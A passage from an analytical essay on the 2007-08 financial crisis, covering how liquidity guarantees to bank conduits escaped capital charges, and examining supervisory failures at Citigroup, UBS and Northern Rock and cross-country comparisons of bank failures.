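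Regulators required no capital against a liquidity guarantee because it formally covered a shortage of cash, not bad assets. But under most of the contracts, an asset counted as in default only when it was downgraded below investment grade or, if it was unrated, when missed payments rose above some threshold. Both tend to happen slowly, and half of the outstanding commercial paper had a maturity of 28 days or less. Investors who saw trouble coming could let their paper mature and collect from the bank before the assets counted as in default.

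In practice, a liquidity guarantee protected investors as well as a credit guarantee did, but without the capital requirement. Extendible notes were riskier for investors because the bank might not have to pay for up to 60 more days, during which the assets could default. SIVs also issued longer-term debt, most of it with no guarantee. The bank's guarantee usually covered only about 25 percent of an SIV's liabilities, according to Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2010), the working-paper version of the same study.

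### The capital formula

The minimum capital for a loan, a security or a guarantee was:

capital = 8 percent × risk weight × conversion factor × exposure

The risk weight depends on the type of asset. It was 100 percent for an ordinary corporate loan and, under the American rules of 2004, 20 percent for a triple-A asset-backed security. The conversion factor turns a promise into an equivalent amount of lending. It was 100 percent for assets the bank owned and for credit guarantees. For liquidity guarantees of a year or less, it was zero until 2004 and 10 percent afterwards. (Securities held for trading, like many of those at UBS, came under separate rules.)

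For $10 billion of assets, the formula gives:

| | Risk weight 100% | Risk weight 20% |
|---|---|---|
| On the balance sheet, or behind a credit guarantee | $800 million | $160 million |
| Behind a liquidity guarantee, before the 2004 rule | $0 | $0 |
| Behind a liquidity guarantee, after the 2004 rule | $80 million | $16 million |

A 5 percent fall in the assets costs the bank $500 million. If the assets are on its balance sheet at full weight, the $800 million of capital held against them absorbs the loss and leaves $300 million. If they are in a vehicle backed by the bank's liquidity guarantee, the bank holds only $80 million against them, and the other $420 million of the loss comes out of the capital that was supposed to protect the rest of its business.

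Banks would have held too little capital against triple-A securities even on the balance sheet, because $160 million doesn't cover a $500 million loss either. The low risk weight was a separate mistake, and the low conversion factor made the shortfall worse.

### The 2004 rule

Conduits nearly lost their capital advantage after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar vehicles, collapsed in 2001. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, required companies to put such a vehicle on their balance sheets if they bore most of its risks or received most of its rewards. Without a change to the capital rules, banks would have had to hold full capital against many of their conduits.

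The Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OTS and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, prevented this in July 2004. Their joint rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance*, let banks permanently leave conduit assets out of the risk-weighted total, even when their accounts included them. It also introduced the 10 percent factor for short-term liquidity guarantees, which raised the charge from nothing to a tenth of the full amount, but banks no longer faced a much larger increase. The trade publication Asset Securitization Report noted in *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules* that some people had seen an earlier version of the rule as a relief package for the conduit industry.

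The regulators understood much of the danger. They wrote that even a short-term liquidity guarantee exposed a bank to credit risk, because the bank might have to buy assets at the first sign of trouble. They also thought that banks usually paid more than market value for rated assets bought under these guarantees, in effect insuring the investors.

The regulators had proposed a factor of 20 percent. Seven commenters called this too high given how small past losses had been, and six of them suggested 5 to 10 percent. The regulators largely agreed, adding that recent examinations suggested 10 percent was closer to the capital that banks set aside by their own estimates. But past losses were a poor guide, because a guarantee of this kind costs almost nothing while investors keep renewing, and the whole amount can fall due within weeks if they stop.

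To qualify for the 10 percent factor, a guarantee could not cover assets that were 90 days or more past due, or rated assets that had dropped below investment grade. These limits were weaker than they sound, because a triple-A bond can lose a lot of value before it reaches either threshold, and investors in 30-day paper would usually have pulled out by then.

American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets without risk weights. Regulators refused a request to exempt conduits from it, so any conduit on a bank's balance sheet still counted. The accounting rule let a bank keep a conduit off its balance sheet by selling the conduit's expected loss to someone else, and the expected loss on highly rated assets was tiny. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that the notes banks sold for this purpose came to 0.1 percent of conduit assets. For a $10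 billion conduit, that is $10 million, which would have covered 2 percent of a $500 million loss. Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of paper to keep them off its balance sheet, and ended up with less than $1 billion of conduit assets on it.

### Who used conduits and who took the losses

Acharya and colleagues used Moody's reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009. They reasoned that if banks set up conduits to save capital, banks with less capital should have used them more and preferred the guarantees that reduced their capital requirements.

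They tested this on 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion of assets. Banks whose equity-to-assets ratio was 2.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) lower had more liquidity-guaranteed paper, by about 10 percent of their equity. This is a large difference, since such paper averaged 25 percent of equity. They found no such relation for paper with credit guarantees, which served the same purpose for investors but did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold. The comparison is clever but weaker than it looks, because these banks had little credit-guaranteed paper (less than 2 percent of equity on average).

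The banks' official capital ratios were not clearly related to their use of conduits. Acharya and colleagues expected this, because moving assets into a conduit improves the official ratio.

The timing is also consistent with banks using conduits to hold less capital. Conduit paper stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started again in late 2004. Commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper then rose from $500 billion to $900 billion by July 2007. Housing finance was booming in those years anyway, so the dates alone don't prove much. Stronger evidence comes from mortgage lenders and structured finance firms, which did not face the same capital rules and showed no similar increase in liquidity guarantees.

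Investors in conduits lost very little. Only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. Nobody published loss rates for conduit assets as a whole, so Acharya and colleagues assumed rates of 5 and 15 percent. These rates imply losses of $68 billion to $204 billion for the sponsors and about $2 billion to $5 billion for investors. Commercial banks account for roughly three-quarters of the sponsors' losses, or $51 billion to $154 billion. The assumed rates aren't obviously too high, since State Street's announced loss was about 23 percent of its conduit assets.

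Over the three days around August 9, the share price of a bank whose conduit paper equaled its equity, as Citibank's roughly did, fell about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a similar bank with no conduits.

Some banks were far more exposed than the average. Sachsen LB had sponsored $12.5 billion of commercial paper with $1.3 billion of core capital, so a fall of a little over 10 percent in the value of the conduits' assets would have wiped out that capital. It could not honor its guarantees and had to be rescued on August 17, 2007. Carvajal and colleagues warn that tight rules push risk outside the regulatory perimeter, but here the banks moved the assets outside and kept most of the risk.

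### Whether a full charge would have stopped it

Banks earned about 0.1 percent of assets a year on conduits before the run, judging by the few that reported this revenue. Acharya and colleagues assume that equity costs a bank 5 percentage points a year more than short-term debt. Holding 8 percent capital against a conduit's assets would then cost an extra 0.4 percent of those assets a year (8 percent × 5 percent), turning the 0.1 percent gain into a 0.3 percent loss. They conclude that a full capital charge would probably have discouraged banks from setting up conduits, even though it would not have covered every possible loss.

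This depends heavily on the risk weight. At 20 percent, the capital needed is 1.6 percent of assets and costs 0.08 percent a year, which leaves a profit of 0.02 percent. So applying the on-balance-sheet charge to triple-A securities in the United States might not have deterred banks much. It would have mattered more in Europe, where the older international rules gave highly rated securities higher weights than the Basel II rules that some banks had adopted by 2007. European Union banks sponsored 70 percent of the conduits that simply bought securities to earn the margin, according to *Out of the Shadows?* (Thiemann 2012), a comparison of Spain, France and Germany.

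### Spain and Portugal

Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital against assets in a conduit as against assets on the balance sheet, and Acharya and colleagues found that Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits. Thiemann found one, at Banco Santander, but Spanish exposure was negligible compared with Germany's $228 billion in June 2007.

Thiemann attributes the difference mostly to who wrote the accounting rules. Spain's bank supervisor wrote them for banks and could make a bank count a vehicle as its own, while Germany's supervisor had no such role. According to *The Housing Boom and Bust in Spain* (Garcia-Herrero and Fernández de Lis, 2008), after 2004 the Spanish supervisor treated securitized assets as still belonging to the bank if the bank kept a significant exposure to them. Only 6 or 7 percent of Spanish securitization was truly off the balance sheet.

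Two countries are a small sample, and Spain was unusual in other ways. Its banks were financing a housing boom at home and had little need to invest abroad, so they might have set up few conduits whatever the rules. The Banco de España, Spain's central bank and bank supervisor, also credited the banks' early resilience to their retail business and the reserves they had built up in good years. But Britain had a housing boom too, and British sponsors had $196 billion of conduit paper in January 2007, which makes it harder to explain the Spanish case by the boom alone.

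Spain's approach made banks hold capital against risks that banks elsewhere also kept but backed with much less capital. It did not make mortgage lending safe, and Garcia-Herrero and Fernández de Lis acknowledged that it left most of the housing risk concentrated in the banks.

### A gap, lax examination or a bad rule

A conduit was outside the regulatory perimeter, since no regulator set its capital. But the bank that guaranteed it was inside, and a capital rule already covered the guarantee. It is hard to call this a gap in coverage, because regulators could fix it without a new law or any power over conduits. In 2004 they used their existing authority to raise the factor in that rule from zero to 10 percent, and they could have chosen 20 or 100. *Manufacturing Tail Risk* (Acharya, Cooley and colleagues, 2009) uses "gaps" to mean weaknesses in the capital rules that already applied to banks.

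Lax examination partly explains why banks held so little capital against their guarantees. Conduits were public knowledge. A 2003 Moody's guide explained that they let a bank finance its customers without holding more capital, and the 2004 rule drew on examiners' reviews of the guarantees. A bank with $80 million of capital behind a $10 billion guarantee was complying with that rule. Still, supervisors could have picked out the extreme cases. The median bank in the 2013 study had no conduit paper, so a bank with guarantees of nearly ten times its capital should have stood out. Supervisors also did not always ask how much a guarantee they knew about could cost. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the OCC knew about Citigroup's similar promises on CDO paper but looked only at whether the bank had a process for reviewing them.

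The design of the rule explains more. It required very different amounts of capital for two promises that protected investors almost equally well, and banks mostly chose the one that required less. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez cautioned in 2010 that all their evidence on how conduits performed came from after the fact, and that poor risk management or weak governance might also explain why banks took these risks. Those failings and the rule's design could easily both have played a part. A manager who thinks a guarantee will never be called has a strong reason to sell more of it when the rules require almost no capital. Regulators who used the banks' own estimates to set the capital charge were likely to repeat the banks' mistake.

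On balance, conduits with liquidity guarantees support the supervision account, which covers poor rules as well as poor oversight. Extending the perimeter to conduits would have helped little if regulators had then applied the same low risk weight to their triple-A bonds.

The perimeter account fits SIVs better, because most of their debt had neither a bank guarantee nor any capital requirement behind it. It is also a better fit for the conduit paper, about a quarter of the total, that came from sponsors other than commercial banks. By the end of 2008, 15.3 percent of the paper sponsored by mortgage lenders had defaulted, compared with 0.6 percent of the paper sponsored by commercial banks.

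## What supervisors did at Citigroup, UBS and Northern Rock

Citigroup, UBS and Northern Rock were all inside the regulatory perimeter. Each had a supervisor with the legal power to examine it and order changes, and each needed a government rescue. If the crisis was a failure of supervision, there should be something their supervisors could have noticed or done in time.

Supervisors obtain information about a bank, judge whether its risks are acceptable, demand changes if they aren't, and enforce those demands if the bank resists. Weakness at one step can waste the work done at the others, as when an examiner spots a danger and writes a stern letter but the bank carries on as before.

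### Citigroup's supervisors

Several agencies supervised Citigroup. The OCC was responsible for Citibank, the group's main bank. It told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that its permanent team there had about 50 examiners, who could also call on 40 economists and mathematicians to check the bank's models (OCC, 2010). The Federal Reserve supervised the parent company and several other subsidiaries. The SEC was responsible for the American securities dealer but examined it only once every three years, as the law professor Arthur Wilmarth notes in *Citigroup* (2014), a case study of the bank's near-collapse.

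The CDO business crossed these boundaries. The securities dealer assembled the CDOs, and many of them raised money by selling short-term commercial paper. Citibank promised to buy the paper if investors stopped buying it. These promises, called liquidity puts, resembled the guarantees banks gave to conduits and left Citibank with the risk of the super senior tranche.

The OCC has pointed out that the law restricted its power to examine the dealer, so its examiners had no direct knowledge of the loans behind the CDOs. This gap in their information lay between two supervisors of the same group, not at the edge of regulation, and it didn't stop them from examining the puts, which were Citibank's own promises. The puts came to $25 billion, over a third of Citibank's $72 billion of equity at the end of 2006. The OCC checked only Citibank's process for reviewing such promises, but it could have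 told the bank to find out exactly what it had guaranteed.

### The warnings of 2005

Citigroup had helped Enron and other clients disguise their debts, and in 2003 it signed agreements with the OCC and the New York Fed to tighten its controls. Checking compliance took up a good deal of supervisors' attention. A New York Fed letter to the bank described a review of complex deals that might cause legal trouble or damage Citigroup's reputation (Hill 2005). The review made sense after Enron, but it had little to do with how much Citigroup could lose on its own holdings.

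Examiners did notice other problems. In January 2005 the OCC concluded that growth in the CDO business had taken precedence over risk management. The New York Fed's *Citibank London Correlation Book* (2005) recorded that a new pricing method at a London trading desk did not handle super senior tranches well. It also reported that the structured credit business had earned $8 million in revenue in the first nine months of the year, $125 million less than planned. A business that badly needed income and could not properly price super senior tranches deserved watching, although the desk had recently cut its risk, according to the same notes.

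The OCC gave Citigroup its sharpest warning in December 2005. The OCC said that the bank's credit derivatives business had far outgrown its controls, and that it was considering ways to limit what the bank could do in future. Wilmarth finds no effective action afterwards, but the OCC says Citigroup responded by cutting back trading and replacing managers. Both may be right, because the pressure seems to have changed one business without changing how the group treated risk.

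The Federal Reserve had used a stronger tool in March 2005, when it barred Citigroup from large acquisitions until the bank improved its compliance and risk management. Fed staff recommended lifting the ban in February 2006, citing substantial progress but conceding that many of the new processes were still unproven. The OCC agreed, only two months after its warning letter, and the Fed lifted the ban in April. Citigroup then bought several companies. By September 2007 its balance sheet had reached $2.36 trillion, up 58 percent in two and a half years.

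Citigroup was also promising more loans to companies, many for buyouts, and planned to sell these loans to other lenders. Its limit on the unsold loans rose from $35 billion in June 2005 to $50 billion in September 2006 and $100 billion in March 2007. The OCC's 2003 agreement was still in force at the time of the first increase but did not cover this kind of lending.

When buyers for buyout loans disappeared in the summer of 2007, Citigroup was left with $69 billion of commitments to finance buyouts. It had booked about 80 percent of its buyout and bridge loans in a subsidiary that the New York Fed supervised. That subsidiary couldn't afford to keep them, so Citigroup moved them to Citibank, which a different agency, the OCC, supervised.

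### How Citigroup came to hold $43 billion of super senior risk

In November 2007, Citigroup disclosed $43 billion of super senior exposure to subprime mortgages. It later gave the closing date of every deal in written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), and these dates show how much had built up before the Fed lifted its ban on acquisitions:

| | Liquidity puts | Tranches Citigroup kept |
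|---|---|---|
| Exposure | $25 billion | $18 billion |
| Number of deals | 17 | 30 |
| Closed by March 31, 2006 | 17 | 5 |
| Closed later | 0 | 25 |

The OCC later linked Citigroup's troubles to the lifting of regulatory restraints. This fits the timing of the tranches, most of which came after the ban on buying other companies ended, but every deal with a liquidity put had closed before then. The ban did not stop Citigroup from guaranteeing CDO paper.

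According to the OCC, the early deals contained good-quality securities and the CDO business added riskier subprime ones later, so an examiner who approved a put in 2004 could have been right at the time. The OCC would have needed to reassess the puts as the securities changed, but it continued to regard them as low-risk because of their high credit ratings.

Citigroup's own tests gave no warning either. Murray Barnes, a former risk manager there, described three stress tests to the Commission. Two replayed market movements over 65-day periods going back to the late 1990s and showed no loss on the super senior tranches, because such tranches had never lost value in those years. The third allowed for judgment and was meant to capture an event with a 3 in 10,000 chance, but it assumed only a tiny fall in value.

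An examiner checking procedures would have found three stress tests, one of them very demanding on paper. But the results showed no losses on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage securities even in the worst case, and an examiner could have asked why without having to forecast house prices.

In early 2007 the OCC looked closely at the London desk, which had been building up super senior positions since the previous year. It judged the risk high and decided it needed to do more work. Just before it sent its letter, Citigroup put someone the OCC trusted in charge of the desk. By then the exposure was already considerable, and the figures Citigroup reported late in 2007 were much larger than those in the risk reports examiners had seen earlier. The OCC had judged the risk correctly, but late and from poor figures, and Citigroup had changed the desk's manager without reducing the position.

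### The $13 billion and the $55 billion

On October 15, 2007, Citigroup told investors that its investment bank had $13 billion of subprime exposure. A presentation to a committee of its board that day put the figure at $55 billion. That total consisted of the $13 billion, $16 billion of super senior tranches, and $27 billion of liquidity puts and similar promises (the parts add up to slightly more because of rounding).

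Chuck Prince, then the chief executive, told the Commission that people inside and outside the company had seen super senior positions as fundamentally different from the subprime holdings that were already losing money. His account is believable given the stress tests, but it was also convenient, since Citigroup was about to pay $75 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about these positions.

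The SEC asked Citigroup about its subprime exposure in June 2007. Citigroup answered that it was leaving out $43 billion of puts and super senior tranches because a default was extremely unlikely. The SEC accepted this reason and did not make Citigroup change its public figures. Investors learned of the $43 billion about five months after the SEC did.

Prince himself seems to have wanted firmer supervision, at least of buyout lending. At a dinner that month, he asked Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson whether regulators could "order us not to take all these risks", according to an account that Wilmarth quotes. Citigroup feared losing business to competitors if it pulled back alone. A supervisor who limited all the big banks at once could have removed that worry.

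### The OCC's letter of February 2008

In *Supervisory Letter 2008-05* (2008), sent to Prince's successor, Vikram Pandit, on February 14, 2008, the OCC found that Citigroup's risk managers had either lacked the authority to restrain the business or failed to use it. When the London desk wanted higher limits, the risk managers "stood down" because senior managers supported the increase. They also let the limit on some of the riskiest buyout loans rise from $8 billion to $20 billion, although they knew that lending standards had fallen.

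According to the letter, Citigroup kept its super senior tranches because selling or hedging them would have reduced its income. The New York desk had a limit on such tranches, but the London desk had none. Directors heard that Citigroup had much less subprime exposure than its competitors, but this comparison referred to its consumer lending and left out the CDOs.

Some of the problems described in the letter were on record. An examiner comparing the two desks could have seen that one had a limit and the other did not, and the $100 billion loan limit had been in place for months before the market closed. It is easy to write a letter like this after the losses, when everyone knows which desk to look at. The OCC has also argued that a weak corporate culture is hard to detect in good times, which may excuse it for missing the culture but not the problems on record.

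Citigroup wrote off more than $130 billion between mid-2007 and early 2010. The Treasury gave it $25 billion of capital in October 2008 as part of a program for nine large banks. In November, officials feared Citigroup would fail, according to SIGTARP's *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), a review by the inspector general for the bailout program. They provided another $20 billion and guaranteed a pool of about $300 billion of assets against severe losses. Investors remained worried, and in 2009 the Treasury converted $25 billion of its holding into common stock, which left the government owning about a third of the company.

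Geithner told the Commission that the New York Fed had not done enough with the authority it had. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Board reviewed the New York Fed's supervision of Citigroup and called it "less than effective". One criticism was that the New York Fed had not been disciplined about checking whether Citigroup had fixed the problems examiners raised.

The OCC has a partial defense, because the Citigroup national banks it supervised lost $6.3 billion in 2008, while the rest of the group lost $21.4 billion. But the Federal Reserve supervised the whole group, so this mostly shifts the blame from the OCC to the Federal Reserve.

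### UBS's invisible $50 billion

UBS wrote off about $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008. Its supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, investigated and published a summary, *Subprime Crisis* (2008). The largest loss, about $21.7 billion, came from super senior CDO tranches with a face value of $50 billion. UBS had built the CDOs itself and kept these top slices because they were hard to sell. Until August 2007, its senior managers didn't grasp how much subprime risk the bank had.

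UBS controlled its traders mainly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a position could lose over a short period on all but the worst days. Banks based these estimates on past prices. Highly rated tranches had hardly moved in price, so their estimated risk was almost zero, and they did not appear in key risk reports. The capital rules for trading positions also set capital at a multiple of VaR, usually at least three, so these tranches required almost no capital.

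Hedging made the positions even harder to see because UBS reported them net, so a position it considered hedged did not appear in the figures given to senior managers. Some of these hedges covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses.

Suppose a desk holds $10 billion of tranches and buys protection against the first 3 percent of losses, or $300 million. The bank's model assigns almost no probability to a larger loss, so the reported exposure is zero and senior managers never see the position. If the tranches then fall by 20 percent, the hedge covers $300 million of the $2 billion loss and the bank bears the remaining $1.7 billion.

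A limit on the face value of the tranches would have caught this, because it doesn't depend on a model. The Swiss commission acknowledged that most of the business lines had no such limit. UBS also had no hard limit on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007. Its managers had discussed one since 2005, and a risk committee rejected a request for one in March 2007. In the meantime, the investment bank could borrow from the rest of the group on favorable terms, regardless of what it wanted to buy.

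The Swiss commission found that UBS had violated the legal requirement of proper business conduct, but it did not fault the bank for having no balance sheet limit. It called the decision not to set one "not objectionable from a supervisory perspective" and a legitimate exercise of business judgment. So even after the losses, UBS's supervisor saw no reason why it should have demanded a limit. Yet before the end of 2008 it imposed a kind of limit by ordering UBS and Credit Suisse to meet a minimum leverage ratio.

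The Swiss commission said little about its own performance. It wrote that even "the relevant supervisory authorities" had failed to recognize the danger in time, and that nobody could have foreseen how the crisis would unfold. It did not explain what it had asked UBS before August 2007 or what UBS had answered. It had required UBS to investigate itself first, and then agreed with the bank's findings in all important respects. The summary is therefore good evidence of what went wrong inside UBS but weak evidence about its supervisors.

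The claim that nobody could have foreseen the crisis is partly fair. UBS's own analysts published gloomy research on subprime mortgages in 2007, but they did not expect triple-A securities to suffer. But some competitors had begun cutting their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006. UBS's internal auditors had also told the risk committee that a triple-A CDO tranche could lose value much more suddenly than a triple-A corporate bond. The committee asked for a detailed study, which arrived after the crisis had begun.

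The first step was the weakest at UBS. Its managers did not have a clear total of their subprime positions, so a supervisor who relied on their reports could not have had one either. Swiss officials would have had to ask for the gross figure to find the $50 billion. In October 2008, the Swiss government put 6 billion francs of capital into UBS, and the central bank agreed to take up to $60 billion of its hard-to-sell assets.

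### Northern Rock's funding

Northern Rock lent mostly to ordinary British homebuyers and had almost no exposure to American subprime loans. It had quickly grown into Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. By 2007, deposits provided only about a quarter of its funding. The rest came from wholesale markets, where it borrowed from other financial institutions and sold bonds backed by its mortgages. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could no longer refinance its debts as they fell due, even though its borrowers were still paying their mortgages.

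On September 14 the Bank of England announced emergency support, and depositors began queuing outside the branches. The run eased after the Treasury promised on September 17 to guarantee deposits. The Treasury later extended the guarantee to some wholesale lenders. In total it covered as much as £51 billion, according to the National Audit Office (2009), which checks British government spending.

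Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised the bank and had the power to demand safer funding. Its internal auditors reviewed how it had used that power between January 2005 and August 9, 2007. The Financial Services Authority published a summary in March 2008 that identified four failings:

- The supervisors had not pressed Northern Rock's managers on how changing markets could hurt its business model.
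- Their own managers had not properly checked the quality of their work.
- Too few people were supervising the bank.
- The FSA had not made sure that supervisors used all the information it had about risks.

Supervisors held eight regular meetings with Northern Rock from 2005 to 2007, with none in 2005 and only one in 2006, according to *The blame game* (Moore, 2008). Of the seven in 2007, five took place on a single day and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same period. Northern Rock was also the only firm in the FSA's high-impact group without a program for reducing its risks.

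For much of this time, the team supervising Northern Rock specialized in insurance companies. The FSA grouped the bank with similar ones only in February 2007, when its business model was already well established. Three department heads oversaw it during the period. Accountancy Age's *No contact between watchdogs and auditors in the year before crisis* reports that the FSA also had no contact with the bank's outside auditors, PwC, throughout 2006.

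In early 2006 an FSA panel decided that Northern Rock needed less attention and extended the time between its major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The panel had no serious financial analysis of the bank, because FSA procedures did not require the supervisors to provide any. The auditors thought such an analysis might have drawn attention to the bank's rapid growth, thin margins and reliance on wholesale markets. Anyone could have found all three in its published accounts.

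The FSA had put more effort into deciding whether Northern Rock could use its own risk models to set its capital requirements under the new Basel II rules, and it gave permission at the end of June 2007. The risk weight on the bank's ordinary mortgages fell from 50 percent to about 15 percent. With a minimum requirement of 8 percent, the capital needed for a £100,000 mortgage dropped from £4,000 to about £1,200. In July the bank announced that it would raise its dividend.

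Northern Rock's models may well have been accurate in predicting few defaults, but they measured losses on mortgages, and the bank's weakness was its funding. More capital would not have reopened the wholesale markets, though it might have reassured some lenders. The FSA approved the models less than three months before the run, which suggests officials could examine a bank in depth and still overlook the risk most likely to bring it down.

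The FSA's internal auditors described Northern Rock as an extreme case that did not reflect how the FSA usually supervised important firms. The FSA's contact with other banks' outside auditors gives some reason to doubt this. In 2006 it also had no contact with Bradford & Bingley's auditors, and it spoke with HBOS's auditors about that bank only once, by telephone. Both banks were British mortgage lenders that relied heavily on wholesale funding, and both failed or needed rescuing in 2008.

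### Why examiners held back

In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He and Christopher McCurdy, a New York Fed official, interviewed dozens of employees, and the results were meant to stay secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

Beim concluded that the biggest obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture. Its staff had become too cautious and too deferential to the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often made them merge their findings into an agreed institutional view, which weakened strong criticisms. He recommended hiring expert examiners who were willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

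This explains how an agency can have good information and still make weak demands. An examiner who thinks a position is dangerous has to persuade a manager, who has to persuade colleagues, while the bank reports record profits and its experts insist the risk is negligible. If each person softens the finding a little, the bank may receive only a polite request for better documentation.

The evidence is testimony from people who already knew what had happened. But they were criticizing their own employer in a review they had no reason to expect would become public, which makes their testimony more convincing than most official self-criticism. It can't fully explain Citigroup's failure, though, because the New York Fed also supervised JPMorgan Chase, which came through the crisis in much better shape.

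Wilmarth adds a financial motive. The OCC gets most of its budget from fees paid by the banks it supervises, and the biggest banks pay the most. The Federal Reserve doesn't depend on such fees, but senior bankers have often sat on the boards of its regional banks, including New York's. These arrangements could well make supervisors reluctant to offend a large bank, but they don't explain why the OCC was sometimes blunt with Citigroup in 2005 and then failed to follow through.

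Some of the deference was also official policy. In its response to the Northern Rock audit, the FSA's board repeated that a bank's directors and managers are mainly responsible for keeping it sound. The British Bankers' Association agreed and added that no amount of regulation could prevent every wrong decision. The Swiss commission's remark about business judgment reflects a similar view. A supervisor who starts from this position will naturally ask whether a bank has good procedures, and hesitate to tell it that a profitable business is too large. Complaints about slow or timid supervision came up again after Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse failed in 2023.

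### Whether better supervision would have changed the outcome

The most obvious objection is that the banks might have failed even with better supervision. The FSA's board wrote that acceptable supervision would "by no means" necessarily have changed what happened to Northern Rock. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, more cautiously called the question impossible to judge. Both had an interest in saying so, but the objection still needs an answer for each bank.

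The effect of a supervisory limit is easiest to estimate for UBS. If a supervisor had capped the bank's super senior holdings at $10 billion and they had lost the same proportion of their value, UBS would have lost about $4.3 billion on them instead of $21.7 billion. It would still have had roughly $21 billion of other write-downs, but the cap would have cut the total by about 40 percent.

Citigroup is a harder case because its problems were so widespread. Officials' first list of assets to guarantee in November 2008 included $12 billion of CDOs, already heavily written down, and $16 billion of buyout loans. It also included $85 billion of second mortgages and credit lines, and $57 billion of subprime and other risky mortgages from the consumer business. Stopping the CDO desks would have prevented some of the largest early losses, but supervisors would also have had to restrain the mortgage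 lending.

Limits on one part of the bank could also push risk into another. The OCC understood that London's super senior positions grew after Citigroup had capped the CDO business in New York. Carvajal and colleagues made a similar argument about the regulatory perimeter, but here the risk moved between two desks of a supervised bank. A group-wide limit would have covered both desks, and the Federal Reserve could have demanded one.

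Whether supervisors could have saved Northern Rock depends a lot on when they acted. A lender that has to refinance £2 billion every month, for example, can survive six months of closed markets if its supervisor makes it hold £12 billion of cash and government bonds. A buffer like that would have given Northern Rock time to look for a buyer and might have avoided the queues. But the market for new mortgage bonds was still largely shut a year later, so a bank with this business model would probably have run out of money eventually. To save it, the FSA would have had to slow its growth or make it raise more deposits several years earlier, when the bank looked very successful.

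Some of the damage at Northern Rock came from weaknesses that better examination of the bank would not have fixed. Britain had no special legal procedure for closing a failing bank while protecting its depositors, and deposit insurance covered only part of most large balances. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* notes that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA recognized in 2004 that there were gaps in their ability to handle a failing bank, but did not make them a priority.

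Defenders of the perimeter account can also point out that Northern Rock's trouble began outside the perimeter. The vehicles that had borrowed short-term to buy British mortgage bonds were facing runs, and Northern Rock's supervisors had no authority over them. If regulators had made the vehicles fund themselves more safely, the market for those bonds might not have closed so abruptly.

This explains the trigger well, but it is weaker on why Northern Rock was the first British bank to fall. Other mortgage lenders faced the same closed market, and those with more deposits could keep going without it. The FSA could have limited how far a British bank relied on foreign investment vehicles without having any power over the vehicles themselves. Tighter rules for the vehicles would probably also have made them buy fewer mortgage bonds, in which case Northern Rock could not have grown so fast.

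## Comparing failures across firms and countries

Citigroup, UBS and Northern Rock all needed rescuing, so their records can't show whether supervision usually makes banks safer. Answering that question requires comparing firms that had more supervision with firms that had less, including firms that survived.

### Wachovia and the dissenters' argument

Hennessey and colleagues agreed with the Commission's majority that the SEC had barely regulated the investment banks. But they didn't think this was an essential cause of the crisis, because commercial banks under much closer supervision failed too. Their example is Wachovia, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC all supervised. It suffered a run in September 2008, and the FDIC for the first time invoked a legal exception that lets it support a bank whose failure would endanger the financial system.

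Much of Wachovia's trouble came from about $120 billion of mortgages on which borrowers could pay less than the interest they owed. It had acquired them in 2006 by buying Golden West, a California savings bank supervised by the OTS, with the Federal Reserve's approval. Both the original lender and the buyer were inside the regulatory perimeter.

The dissenters found the same pattern abroad. Banks failed or needed rescuing in ten European countries, and regulated lenders, not shadow banks, had made the bad property loans in Britain, Ireland and Spain. Spain's strict rule on conduits did not prevent the bad lending there. The dissenters therefore blamed what the failed firms had in common rather than who regulated them.

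This is a good argument against blaming the crisis on the legal status of American investment banks, but a weaker one against the supervision account. The dissenters wrote that some of the European countries had far stricter regimes, but they gave no measure of strictness. Most of these countries also based their capital rules on the same international standards, which the dissenters considered inadequate. If many countries share a bad rule, the supervision account would predict similar failures in all of them.

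### Counting failures and losses

The claim that supervised banks failed just as badly compares failure rates, so it depends on how many firms were in each group. The table includes firms that probably needed their rescues among the failures.

| Group in the United States | Firms | Clear failures | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big investment banks | 5 | 3 (Bear Stearns, Lehman, Merrill Lynch) | 2 (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley) |
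| Largest American-owned deposit-taking groups | 6 | 3 (Citigroup, Wachovia, Washington Mutual) | 1 (Bank of America) |
| All FDIC-insured banks and thrifts | About 8,500 | 465 from 2008 to 2012 | |

The failure rate is 60 to 100 percent for the investment banks and 50 to 67 percent for the big deposit-taking groups. Both samples are too small to support much of a conclusion. Even if all five investment banks failed and only three of the six deposit-taking groups did, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. Only about 5 percent of all insured banks failed, but most insured banks were small local lenders, very different from Lehman.

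Counting failures can also hide a benefit of supervision. Suppose a fall in house prices costs a lightly supervised firm 10 percent of its assets and an otherwise identical but well-supervised firm 5 percent. If both have capital equal to 4 percent of their assets, both fail, even though supervision halved the second firm's loss.

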